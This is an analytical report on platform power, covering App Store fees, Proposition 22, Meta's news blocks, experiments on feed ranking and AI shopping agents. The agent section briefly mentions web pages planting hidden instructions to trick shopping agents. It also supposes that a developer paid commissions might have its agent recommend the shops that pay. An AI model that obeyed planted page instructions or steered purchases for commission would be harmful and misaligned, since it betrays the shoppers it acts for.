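The EU tried to avoid such long cases by writing the rules in advance. Its Digital Markets Act applies to firms with at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU sales or a market value of €75 billion, if their service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The European Commission can also designate firms below these thresholds as "gatekeepers" covered by the Act. It can fine gatekeepers up to 10% of their worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. Unlike Epic in the US, the Commission doesn't have to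 prove that a practice harmed competition.

Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required gatekeepers to allow rival app stores and other payment systems, and to let developers tell users, free of charge, about cheaper offers. The act also requires gatekeepers to rank results fairly, without favouring their own products. Some European politicians want to extend it to AI agents.

Apple responded with new European terms that developers could choose instead of the old ones. Commission on digital sales fell from 30% to 17%, or to 10% for small developers and renewed subscriptions, plus 3% for using Apple's payment system. But Apple also charged €0.50 for each user's first installation in a year, after the first million. This made the new terms a serious risk for some developers, because the developer of a free game with 10 million users would have owed €4.5 million a year even if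 the game earned nothing.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for still restricting how apps could tell users about other offers. Apple then introduced another set of fees in Europe, including a 5% charge on linked digital sales. It has responded to every rule change in Europe and the US with new fees.

### What happened when fees fell

Apple paid Analysis Group, the firm behind the report in the contempt case, to study developers who took the new European terms. The study, published in November 2025, found that commissions had fallen by about 10 percentage points, but prices stayed the same or rose on 91% of the products. Developers saved roughly €20 million, more than 86% of which went to firms outside the EU. Apple presented this as evidence that the law had done nothing for European consumers.

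The study's finding about prices is plausible regardless of who funded it, because an extra pack of game coins costs nothing to supply. Suppose a game sells 100 packs at €5 or 120 packs at €4, bringing in €500 or €480. The developer keeps €350 or €336 at a 30% commission, and €415 or €398 at 17%, so €5 is the better price either way. The commission therefore comes out of the developer's income, and cutting it does little for today's buyers.

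Lower fees could still help users by making more apps worth building. If a game takes in €100,000 and costs €75,000 to make, it loses money at a 30% fee and earns €8,000 at 17%. A study of prices on existing apps can't measure this effect. Fees also matter more when each sale costs the seller money. An e-book shop that owes a publisher 70% of the price has nothing left after paying Apple 30%, and for years iPhone users couldn't buy books in Amazon's Kindle app. Within about a week of the April 2025 contempt order, Amazon had added a button that took users to its website.

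Epic gives Fortnite players 20% of their spending back as credit if they pay Epic directly instead of through Apple. Soon after the game returned to US iPhones, Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, reported that about 40% of spending went through Epic and 60% through Apple. These figures are Epic's own and cover one game with unusually devoted players. A shift of that size within weeks suggests that the anti-steering rule had protected a good deal of Apple's revenue, but most of the money still went through Apple despite the credit.

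### The stores' case

Apple's payment system is convenient because users store one card and cancel subscriptions in one place. App review also protects users. Google has reported finding over 50 times as much malware in apps sideloaded from the internet as in apps on Google Play. People who sideload may take more risks to begin with, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Security is a much better argument for reviewing apps than for taking 30% of their sales. Apple lets people enter card details in apps to buy shoes or book taxis without any warning, and the appeals court accepted the finding that security was a pretext for its restrictions on links. Rival stores could also review their apps, as Google now requires them to.

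Apple also argues that commissions pay for its programming tools and for access to a very large number of customers. Gonzalez Rogers had found that Apple never tied the rate to the value of its intellectual property. Jeff Johnson, a developer quoted in Tsai, complains that a minority of apps pay for everyone's access, while free apps that earn large sums from adverts pay only the $99 annual fee.

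Free apps make phones more attractive, so Apple has good reason to charge them little and recover the money from other apps. This two-sided pricing argument justifies uneven fees but not their total, and Apple also earns a large margin on the phones that free apps help to sell.

Small developers have the least to gain from leaving Apple's payment system. On a $4.99 purchase, a developer on the 15% rate keeps $4.24 through Apple, or $4.55 through a link with no commission. That gain would disappear if 7% of buyers dropped out on the way to the website, or a little over 1% if Apple charged its proposed 5% fee. Small developers therefore pay the App Store close to what they would pay elsewhere. The App Store's power most affects large sellers of digital goods, such as Epic, which have the lawyers to fight it and customers who might follow them.

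## Uber and Meta against new laws: Proposition 22 and the Canadian news block

Apple answered a court order by allowing links to cheaper payment options and then charging for them. Uber and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have gone further and tried to keep whole laws from applying to them. Besides paying for lobbyists and adverts, as any large firm can, they can show every user a message or withdraw something that millions of people use. Their two best-known fights give some idea of how much political power this adds.

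### The vote on Proposition 22

California's Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), in force since January 2020, presumes that a worker is an employee unless the firm shows, among other things, that the work lies outside its usual business, which is hard for a ride-hailing company to show about driving. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Both threatened to shut down in the state indefinitely, saying they couldn't change their businesses fast enough. An appeals court put the order on hold at the last moment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber, Lyft push Prop. 22 message where you can’t escape it* (2020). In October the appeals court told the companies to start complying within 30 days of the end of the appeal process (The Markup, 2020).

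By then the companies, together with DoorDash and other delivery apps, had put Proposition 22 on the November ballot to get around the courts. It would classify app drivers as contractors by law and give them a health subsidy and a pay guarantee that covered time on a trip but not time spent waiting for one. The campaign for it raised $204 million, a record for an American ballot measure. The unions opposing it raised about $16 million.

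The companies also campaigned inside their apps. Uber showed riders a pop-up warning that if Proposition 22 failed, waits and prices would rise and drivers would lose their livelihoods. Riders had to tap "confirm" before they could order a car. Uber said this was the button everyone taps to request a ride, and changed it to "continue to ride". KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that one driver, Hector Castellanos, had to choose between "Yes on Prop 22" and "Okay" while he was working.

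Some drivers sued, alleging that Uber had pressured them to answer surveys and submit videos backing Proposition 22. They failed to get a court order stopping the messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Push the Boundaries of Future Political Campaigning*. Uber told Axios (*Gig companies face criticism over California campaign tactics*, 2020) that it used the app mainly to mobilise drivers and that 72% of them supported the measure.

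In a University of California poll six weeks before the vote, 39% of likely voters supported Proposition 22, 36% opposed it and 25% were undecided. It passed with 58%. If nobody who had already decided changed their mind, about three-quarters of the undecided voted yes. Undecided voters usually vote no on ballot measures, so something persuaded these voters to vote yes.

### Money or the apps?

The companies' own accounts don't help much in separating the two. By 6 October they had declared about $6.2 million in non-cash contributions, roughly 3% of the $186 million given by then. These covered staff time, customer email lists and messages in the apps. Uber valued one email list at $693,000, but that figure is a poor measure of the list's political value, because the unions couldn't have bought it at any price.

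Heavy spending doesn't guarantee that a ballot measure will pass. In 2010 the electricity company PG&E spent $46 million on a California measure to hold back publicly run power providers, and voters rejected it. Uber and its allies spent more than four times as much on Proposition 22. They also had an easier case to make, because unsure voters tend to leave things alone and PG&E had been asking for a change. Mark DiCamillo, who ran the University of California polls, told the Los Angeles Times for *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020) that a yes vote kept drivers' status as it was, which he thought made a big difference.

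The geography of the vote is the best evidence against a large effect from the pop-ups. Proposition 22 did best in rural counties such as Shasta and Glenn, where 70% voted yes and few people would have seen a message in a ride-hailing app. It lost in five of the nine counties of the San Francisco Bay Area, where Uber and Lyft have their headquarters. In Los Angeles it lost in well-off liberal neighbourhoods such as Santa Monica and Venice, and won in poorer areas including Compton and East Los Angeles. A former head of communications at Uber attributed this to a split between people rich enough to use the apps and people who had worked for them or might do so.

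Rural Californians are also more conservative, though, and might have voted yes without a campaign. The pop-ups could have won over many riders in San Francisco even though most voters there voted no. Uber could test the messages' effect by comparing riders who got them with similar people who didn't, but outsiders have only the vote totals.

The apps probably helped more in other ways. They gave the campaign drivers to feature in its adverts, and more than 120,000 drivers signed up to support it. The adverts persuaded many voters that the measure was good for drivers. In a survey of 23,500 people who had voted by post, 40% of the yes voters said they were ensuring drivers a livable wage. Uber and Lyft could also threaten to leave, and because they had nearly the whole market between them, riders had no large third app to turn to. The appeals court's stay strengthened this threat, because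 if the companies had already hired their drivers as employees by November, a no vote would have changed nothing.

### What the courts left standing

Ballotpedia's *California App Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)* describes a legal challenge that began in January 2021, when Castellanos, three other drivers and the Service Employees International Union asked the California Supreme Court to strike down Proposition 22. The court declined to hear the case, and they refiled in a lower court. A judge there ruled in August 2021 that the measure was unconstitutional, partly because it limited the legislature's power over compensation for injured workers. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in March 2023, and the state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024.

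The legislature can amend Proposition 22 only with a seven-eighths majority, which is close to impossible, so the companies' 2020 win has lasted. It is incomplete, however, because the appeals court removed a clause that restricted later laws on collective bargaining, and in 2025 California gave drivers the right to unionise while remaining contractors. The same deal cut the insurance that Uber and Lyft must carry.

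Uber and Lyft did worse in Massachusetts, where the state's highest court kept a measure similar to Proposition 22 off the 2022 ballot because it mixed unrelated questions. Two years later they settled with the state for $175 million and guaranteed drivers $32.50 an hour for time on trips. The drivers stayed contractors, as in California, but on better terms.

### Power borrowed from customers

Political scientists usually attribute business influence to instrumental power, meaning lobbying and donations, or to structural power, meaning politicians' fear that firms will invest elsewhere. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) adds a third source, platform power. Customers of a large platform come to rely on it daily, and politicians hold back from rules that might annoy them. Culpepper and Thelen argue that voters tend to side with Uber or Amazon against the state, whereas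 they want the state to restrain their electricity company, which they also depend on.

From this they predicted that platforms would seek public fights, while most firms prefer quiet meetings with officials. Their article came out the year before Proposition 22, which fits the prediction very well, as does an earlier fight in New York. In 2015, when the city planned to cap the number of ride-hailing cars, Uber added a "de Blasio" mode to its app, named after the mayor. It showed either no cars or 25-minute waits, and prompted users to email the mayor and council. The city then dropped the plan.

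Three years later New York passed a cap anyway, and Culpepper and Thelen describe several governments that held firm:

- In Denmark, taxi firms and unions made the argument about tax. The largest union paid for comic videos about a driver called Poul Uberman, whose work was undermining the welfare state that his own mother-in-law relied on. Danes watched them 2.4 million times, in a country of 5.7 million, and Uber left in 2017.
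- In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting Free Basics, a free but limited set of internet services, and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning its consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the plan in February 2016.
- Airbnb faced tough rules in New York, Berlin and other cities. Most of its guests live and vote somewhere else, while the neighbours who object to them vote locally.

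Culpepper and Thelen explain the platforms' defeats by saying that people sometimes think as citizens rather than as consumers. This can explain any result after the fact, since a platform's win can be attributed to voters thinking as consumers and a loss to voters thinking as citizens. The claim about where users vote is easier to check, and it explains well why cities have been tougher on Airbnb than on Uber. But it doesn't fit Proposition 22 well, because the places with the most riders were among the most opposed to the measure.

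Culpepper and Thelen expected courts and competition authorities to be the main check on platforms, because customers can't vote judges and regulators out. The Indian case supports this view. But in California, after a judge ruled against Uber and Lyft, the companies asked voters to change the law the judge was applying.

Nieborg, Poell and colleagues, in *Introduction to the special issue on Locating and theorising platform power*, argue that money and dependence also reinforce each other, since a platform at the centre of a market earns more money that it can spend on politics. Uber's $200 million campaign and its riders' habits therefore aren't fully separate causes of Proposition 22's passage.

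### Canada without news on Facebook

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, requires large platforms that carry news to bargain with news outlets over payment. Google and Meta both objected. In August 2023 Meta began blocking Canadians from seeing or sharing articles from Canadian or foreign news outlets on Facebook and Instagram. The act does not apply to platforms that carry no news, so Meta owed the outlets nothing under it.

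Google had also threatened to remove news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. An independent body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, distributes the money to news organisations. The companies probably acted differently because news is worth more to Google than to Meta. People use search engines to find news, among other things, and a search engine without news sites would be noticeably worse. Meta said that news was under 3% of what people saw in their feeds, and its software could show them other content instead.

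*Old News, New Reality* (2024), a report by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university project, measured the effects of the block after a year. Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They hadn't made up the loss on other platforms, so their engagement across all social media was down 43%. Almost a third of the local outlets that used to post on social media had stopped. The report estimated that Canadians were seeing news on Facebook and Instagram 11 million fewer times a day. Some news still got through as screenshots, which the block doesn't catch.

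Lost likes don't measure lost readers or revenue, and the harm to newspapers' finances is harder to establish. *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from Unifor, a union that represents media workers, counts 142 local outlets closed in five years, but that period began before the block, and local papers were already in trouble.

Only about a fifth of Canadians knew of the block a year after it began. This doesn't fit the idea that platforms get their power from an alliance with customers, because Meta didn't need its users to support the block or even notice it. If anything, public opinion was against Meta. Unifor cites a poll in which 80% of Canadians thought that foreign web giants should share revenue with local media. Meta held out because losing news did it little harm but hurt the outlets badly, much as a large shop can drop a supplier without its customers caring.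 This leverage comes from control over what users see, which lobbying money doesn't buy.

### Meta's position in 2026

More than three years on, Meta still blocks news in Canada and may get an exemption without paying. The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) cites a Politico report that Meta and the government were close to an agreement before Canada's trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Under the deal, Meta would stop blocking news, seek commercial deals with publishers and fund two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective. Politico's only source is an unnamed official, and the minister responsible won't discuss the report.

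MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) points out that under such a deal Meta would choose which publishers to pay, much as it did before the act, and would be paying to use their articles in its AI products. Some outlets would welcome the return of free distribution, though many have since moved to YouTube and TikTok. The post also criticizes Canada's broadcasting regulator for having spent 290 days on a complaint that Meta lets minor outlets post news agency stories. If the regulator upheld the complaint, Meta would count as carrying news and the act would apply to it.

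Meta's hopes of changing the Canadian law now depend on Washington as much as on its platforms. Its Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, said that Meta hoped to bring news back by the end of the year and that the trade talks with the United States would "very likely" settle the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, interprets this as a pressure tactic and notes that Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025. This part of Meta's leverage has little to do with its control over how posts are ranked, since an American steelmaker could use trade talks in the same way.

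The government has meanwhile started paying for journalism with public money. In a blog post, *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, law professor Geist (2026) puts new or renewed public support for culture and news in the 2026 budget at about C$1.5 billion and concludes that Canada has largely given up on making platforms pay. Google's deal to pay C$100 million a year is an important exception, but it ends in 2029. By then Google may argue that its AI answers have replaced most links to news.

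### Australia's two attempts

Facebook had already blocked news in Australia in February 2021, while parliament debated a law to make platforms bargain with publishers. The block also removed some health and emergency pages. Good Authority reported that Google used its own services to lobby Australians against the law. Facebook's block lasted about a week. The government amended the law so that a platform with enough voluntary deals could avoid it, and Facebook restored news and signed deals with publishers.

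Both sides could claim to have won, but the outlets' gain depended on Meta renewing its deals with them, and in 2024 it announced that it wouldn't. If the government had then applied the law to Meta, the company could have blocked news again, as it was already doing in Canada.

Under Australia's second law, passed on 20 August 2026, platforms can no longer avoid paying by blocking news. They must pay a levy of 2.5% of their local advertising revenue, reduced by any deals they make with publishers, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, reports that the levy applies whether or not a platform carries news. A platform with A$1 billion in local advertising revenue and no such deals would owe A$25 million either way.

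The Straits Times' *Meta lashes out at Australia’s bid to make tech giants pay publishers* (2026) reported that Meta had called the draft "grossly unfair". Meta has a point in that the law charges it for news it may not use. The levy works more like a tax on advertising than a price for news, which makes it hard to avoid except by getting the United States to object. The law is too new to tell whether Australia will keep it.

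### Does changing the feed change minds?

Uber's pop-ups and Meta's block were visible to everyone. A platform could also quietly use its ranking to show voters more posts that suit its interests. Several randomised experiments have tested whether ranking changes people's political views.

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in collaboration with Meta, and the results appeared in 2023. One of them replaced the usual ranking with a newest-first feed for about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months. According to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw less abuse but more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes hardly changed. Two other experiments in the series, reviewed in *Opinion dynamics*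 (2025), reduced posts from like-minded sources or from reshares and found no effect on polarisation.

These null results are strong evidence that switching off a feed's ranking for three months has little effect on a person's politics, but weaker evidence about what the ranking does over years. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that participants still saw posts chosen and shared by friends who had the normal feed, and still followed accounts that the ranking may have led them to earlier.

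Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its ranked feed or to a newest-first feed for seven weeks. Some had already been using the ranked feed and others hadn't, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it on and switching it off separately.

Switching on the ranked feed moved users' opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had almost no effect. This is probably because the feed promoted conservative activists, and users who had started following them continued to do so after switching it off.

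This could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect, since they switched the ranking off for people who had used it for years. But it doesn't show that Facebook's ranking ever had a similar effect, because X's feed favoured conservative posts in 2023 and Facebook's may not have favoured either side. The X feed also didn't change which party people identified with.

Two further experiments changed the ranking without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that rearranged users' feeds. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing hostility to opponents or to democracy up or down X users' feeds for ten days. This changed how warmly users felt towards the other party by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

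*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. Four of the five rankings tested were meant to reduce hostility, for example by promoting posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find interesting. The fifth added posts from credible news outlets to improve news knowledge. Averaged over all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points, whereas it has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. The effect on a broader index, chosen in advance, was very small, at 0.03 standard deviations. The study found no change in news knowledge, well-being or support for political violence.

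The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, and a change by the platform itself could have a larger effect. However, of the roughly 17,000 people who installed the extension, the results cover only those who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey.

These experiments didn't test whether a company could influence a vote on its own regulation. The X result suggests that views on current issues shift more easily than party loyalty, and few people have firm views on how the law should classify drivers or who should pay for news. A platform that tried this would also risk being caught. MediaPolicy.ca's *Meta’s next content grab* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Brazil's government accused Meta of boosting posts by the president's main election rival and suppressing the president's own. Meta denied it. Researchers can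 check such an accusation if enough users agree to record their feeds, as users did for the X study, but the recording has to start before the campaign.

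## AI shopping agents: the contest over who directs purchases

An AI shopping agent can choose a product and pay for it. On Amazon's site, shoppers see a ranked page and choose what to click, whereas an agent may show them three products or buy one and send a receipt. The agent puts a second allocation algorithm between the customer and the shop, and since 2025 AI companies and retailers have been fighting over whose software makes the choice.

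### From request to receipt

Suppose someone asks an agent for a quiet kettle under $60. Google and Meta have already influenced which agent that person asks, Google by building its Gemini assistant into Android phones and Meta by putting its own into WhatsApp. The agent turns the request into web searches, and the wording of those searches affects the results. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports that ChatGPT often translates French questions into English searches, which gives French users more English-language sources.

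Next the agent retrieves products, mostly by searching the web and reading the pages it finds, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an advisory opinion from France's competition authority. A kettle that doesn't turn up at this stage can't be chosen, however good or cheap it is. Shops have some control over this, since they can send agents a product catalogue or try to keep them off their pages. The opinion cites an estimate by Mirakl, a software company, that an agent could reliably recommend a product from fewer than 1% of French web pages. Mirakl published the estimate while launching a product to fix the problem.

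The agent then ranks what it found and recommends one or a few kettles. Suppose shop A sells a $40 kettle and pays the agent's developer a 2% commission, while shop B sells a $50 kettle and pays 8%. If shoppers buy A's kettle 50% of the time when the agent recommends it, and B's 30% of the time, the developer earns an average of $0.40 per recommendation of A's kettle and $1.20 per recommendation of B's. A developer that cared only about commission would have the agent recommend B's kettle, even though fewer shoppers would buy it, and a shopper shown only that kettle might never learn about A's.

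Payment is the last step. In the simplest version, the agent links to the shop's website and the shopper pays there, as was still the case in France in July 2026. In a fuller version, the shopper pays inside the chat or the agent pays with a saved card, so the shop can no longer see what the customer looked at and compared. *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's English summary of its opinion, warns that shops could offer a worse service without this data.

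### Checkout inside the chatbot

At the end of September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched Instant Checkout in the US, which lets people buy without leaving ChatGPT. In November, OpenAI added a shopping assistant that compares prices, reviews and pictures. It said the assistant's recommendations came from public sources and involved no advertising or affiliate payments. mind Retail (2026), a French trade publication, reports that Perplexity, a smaller AI company, opened in-chat buying to its free users in the US on 25 November. Microsoft added in-chat buying to its Copilot assistant on 8 January 2026.

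OpenAI has since scaled Instant Checkout back to a smaller set of chosen partners because it found signing up and checking large numbers of shops too complicated, according to *Will agentic commerce push more merchants into marketplaces?*, an opinion piece by Jones, the head of a payments consultancy. Early sales were also weak. PPC Land reports that Walmart's checkout inside ChatGPT turned shoppers into buyers only about a third as often as ordinary links to its website. In a survey that Jones cites, 93% of people who shop with agents said customer reviews mattered when they chose from an agent's shortlist, and 89% said the same of a familiar brand. A shop's own page usually offers more of both than a chat window.

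Walmart has kept more of the sale for itself in its arrangement with Google. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart product in Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.

It is unsettled how the developers of shopping agents will get paid. The French opinion cites a study by the consulting firm EY that puts the average cost of having an agent organise a complex task at $1.20 in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single chatbot answer in 2023. Buying a kettle may well cost less, but at $1.20 the developer would need a 3% commission on a $40 kettle to break even. Jones describes the commercial terms between agents and shops as unresolved, and notes that most large marketplaces already pay other websites for sending them customers. A developer paid this way would have a reason to make its agent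 recommend the shops that pay.

Subscriptions also bring in money, but most users don't have one. In March 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and more than 50 million subscribers, so roughly one user in 18 paid. On 9 February it had begun testing adverts in the US for adults on its free and Go plans, but not on its more expensive plans. Perplexity, by contrast, gave up its advertising tests early in 2026 for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic promised in February to keep its assistant, Claude, free of adverts. Google had not put adverts in Gemini by July.

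Perplexity's decision suggests that the need to keep users' trust limits what a chatbot can sell, at least for a small company whose users can easily go elsewhere. Adverts beside an answer do less harm than payments that change the answer, provided users can tell the adverts from the answer. Employers readily followed a freelance site's recommendations, and a chatbot that had earned similar trust could probably take payment for its recommendations for some time before many people noticed.

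### Two sets of rules for buying

To complete a purchase, an agent has to check stock, fill a basket and place an order, which is hard to do reliably on web pages designed for people. OpenAI and Google have each published a protocol, a common technical format, that agents and shops can use instead.

OpenAI introduced its Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) with Instant Checkout in September 2025. A shop applies to take part, submits its catalogue through regular data feeds, and builds the connections an agent needs to order and pay. Google announced its Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) on 11 January 2026, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as partners. Under UCP, a shop puts a file on its own website that lists the services and payment methods it offers, and any agent can read it. EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026) reports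 that Google says the retailer remains the "seller of record", the business that legally makes the sale.

Anyone can use the code of either protocol for free, but OpenAI still decides which shops may sell inside ChatGPT, as its retreat to chosen partners showed. Google's design requires less approval, but Google still decides which products Gemini recommends. Neither protocol specifies how an agent should rank products.

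Few shops had adopted UCP, Google's version, by the spring. In May 2026 the software company Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites and found the UCP file on 26 of them, though a large retailer could be working with Google before it publishes the file. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that steers the protocol in April, so Google and its first retail partners no longer control it alone. According to Jones, large companies also have a less visible advantage because UCP works only with card details that a company already has on file, and marketplaces hold them for hundreds of millions of shoppers.

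### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon began shutting out AI companies before it sued any of them. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Amazon had blocked first the crawler that collects training data for ChatGPT, then the one that fetches live information to answer users' questions. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that helps brands sell through AI agents, told the publication that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

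Comet, a web browser from Perplexity, is harder to keep out because its built-in assistant works in the customer's own browser when asked to find something on Amazon. In November 2025 Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for somebody, and for refusing to stop when asked. On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, barred Comet from making purchases on Amazon while the case went on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). An appeals court paused the order eight days later, on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

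The case depends on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without permission. Amazon had told Perplexity, but not its own customers, to stay away, so the court had to decide who accesses Amazon's computers when Comet shops. According to the judges, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions on where to go next.

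On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges concluded in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. They therefore found Amazon unlikely to win under the federal law or its Californian counterpart, and cancelled the order. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

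The law firm Cooley expects the ruling to give AI developers some protection (*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the decision covers two laws and a temporary order, and that the case goes back to the lower court for further proceedings. Rijo (2026) therefore overstates the ruling in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. The court's reasoning also relies on Comet working from the user's computer, so a court might rule differently on an agent that visits Amazon from its developer's own servers.

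The two companies also disagree about what an agent is. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarizes Perplexity's view that an agent inherits the permissions of its user, so it may browse Amazon if the user may. Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel companies, which identify themselves to a business when they order for somebody else, and wants the right to refuse agents.

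Amazon's complaint also concerned advertising. Agents can skip sponsored search results, and Amazon's advertisers pay only when a human sees an advert. Amazon told the court that it had to build new ways to detect automated visits so that it wouldn't bill advertisers for them, RetailWire reports. Perplexity replied that Amazon was really trying to get rid of a competitor to its own AI shopping tools. Amazon's shopping assistant is Alexa for Shopping, which replaced Rufus in May 2026 and is open to anybody in the US without a Prime membership, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

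### The ban on Muse and the 2026 holiday season

The appeals court had refused to stop Perplexity, but it hadn't ordered Amazon to let agents in. Less than two weeks after the court's last ruling, Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI agent from Meta. Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove it from the assistant altogether, and Meta had refused.

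The security worry is reasonable, since an agent inside a customer's account can see past orders and use saved cards, and a malicious web page can try to trick it with hidden instructions. But a retailer worried mainly about security could publish conditions and admit every agent that met them. Amazon instead plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), despite announcing a partnership with OpenAI in February that included a $50 billion investment. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* had described that deal as a sign that ChatGPT and Amazon might dominate AI shopping together.

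Advertising explains the ban better. Suppose a $50 product earns Amazon $7.50 in commission and, when people shop for themselves, an average of $4 in adverts. A sale through an agent that skips the adverts earns only $7.50. If Amazon blocks the agent, it earns $11.50 from each shopper who comes back to buy without one, and nothing from those who go elsewhere. Blocking therefore pays if more than about 65% come back. Many of Amazon's customers have already paid for Prime, so Amazon can reasonably expect that they will. A shop that sells no adverts earns the same from either kind of sale, so blocking agents loses it money if even one customer goes elsewhere.

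That difference largely explains why Shopify welcomed Muse while Amazon banned it. Shopify provides software for independent online shops and earns most of its money from them, so a sale through an agent is worth about as much to it as any other. Its president, Harley Finkelstein, calls shopping through agents "fundamentally merit-based" and expects it to help small sellers get noticed. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers to divide in roughly this way, with companies like Amazon preferring human visitors, whose attention they can sell to advertisers.

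Most retailers with public positions fall somewhere in between. In October, PYMNTS reported that QVC, the TV shopping company, lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout. Walmart said on 21 October that it was building an Agent Gateway for outside developers. It also planned to introduce profiles in November that let shoppers approve each purchase or set a spending cap, such as $50, $100 or $200. This approach addresses some of the same security concerns as Amazon's ban, but admits agents on Walmart's terms. In November, Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) reported that some sites were accepting agents during the holiday season while others, including Amazon, were blocking them.

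Brands haven't moved their advertising budgets yet. An executive at Flywheel, which advises brands on selling online, told Reuters that the firm wasn't recommending that clients fundamentally shift their budgets overnight.

Meta is poorly placed to complain about Amazon because it has also shut out competitors. In January 2026 it barred rival AI chatbots from the WhatsApp service that businesses use to reach customers, leaving only its own assistant. It later offered to readmit them for a fee, but the European Commission found in April that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and in June ordered Meta to restore access while it investigates. Both companies let outside agents in where that brings them customers and keep them out where it would hurt their business. Shoppers in Singapore can now use Muse to compare products and buy them through Shopee or Lazada, the region's big marketplaces,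 but shoppers in Seattle can't use it on Amazon.

### The French opinion

The Autorité de la concurrence opened its inquiry on its own initiative in January 2026, and about 40 companies and other organisations responded to its consultation. Its opinion contains no accusations of lawbreaking.

The best-known finding of the Autorité de la concurrence's inquiry is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the data company Sensor Tower. The Autorité counts ordinary chatbots as AI agents, along with software that acts for the user, so the market includes a student who asks ChatGPT about a history essay and presumably a programmer who uses Claude. The inquiry also left out the relationship between agents and search engines, though agents rely on search to find products. The 84% figure therefore measures how concentrated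 chatbots are and provides little direct evidence of who steers purchases.

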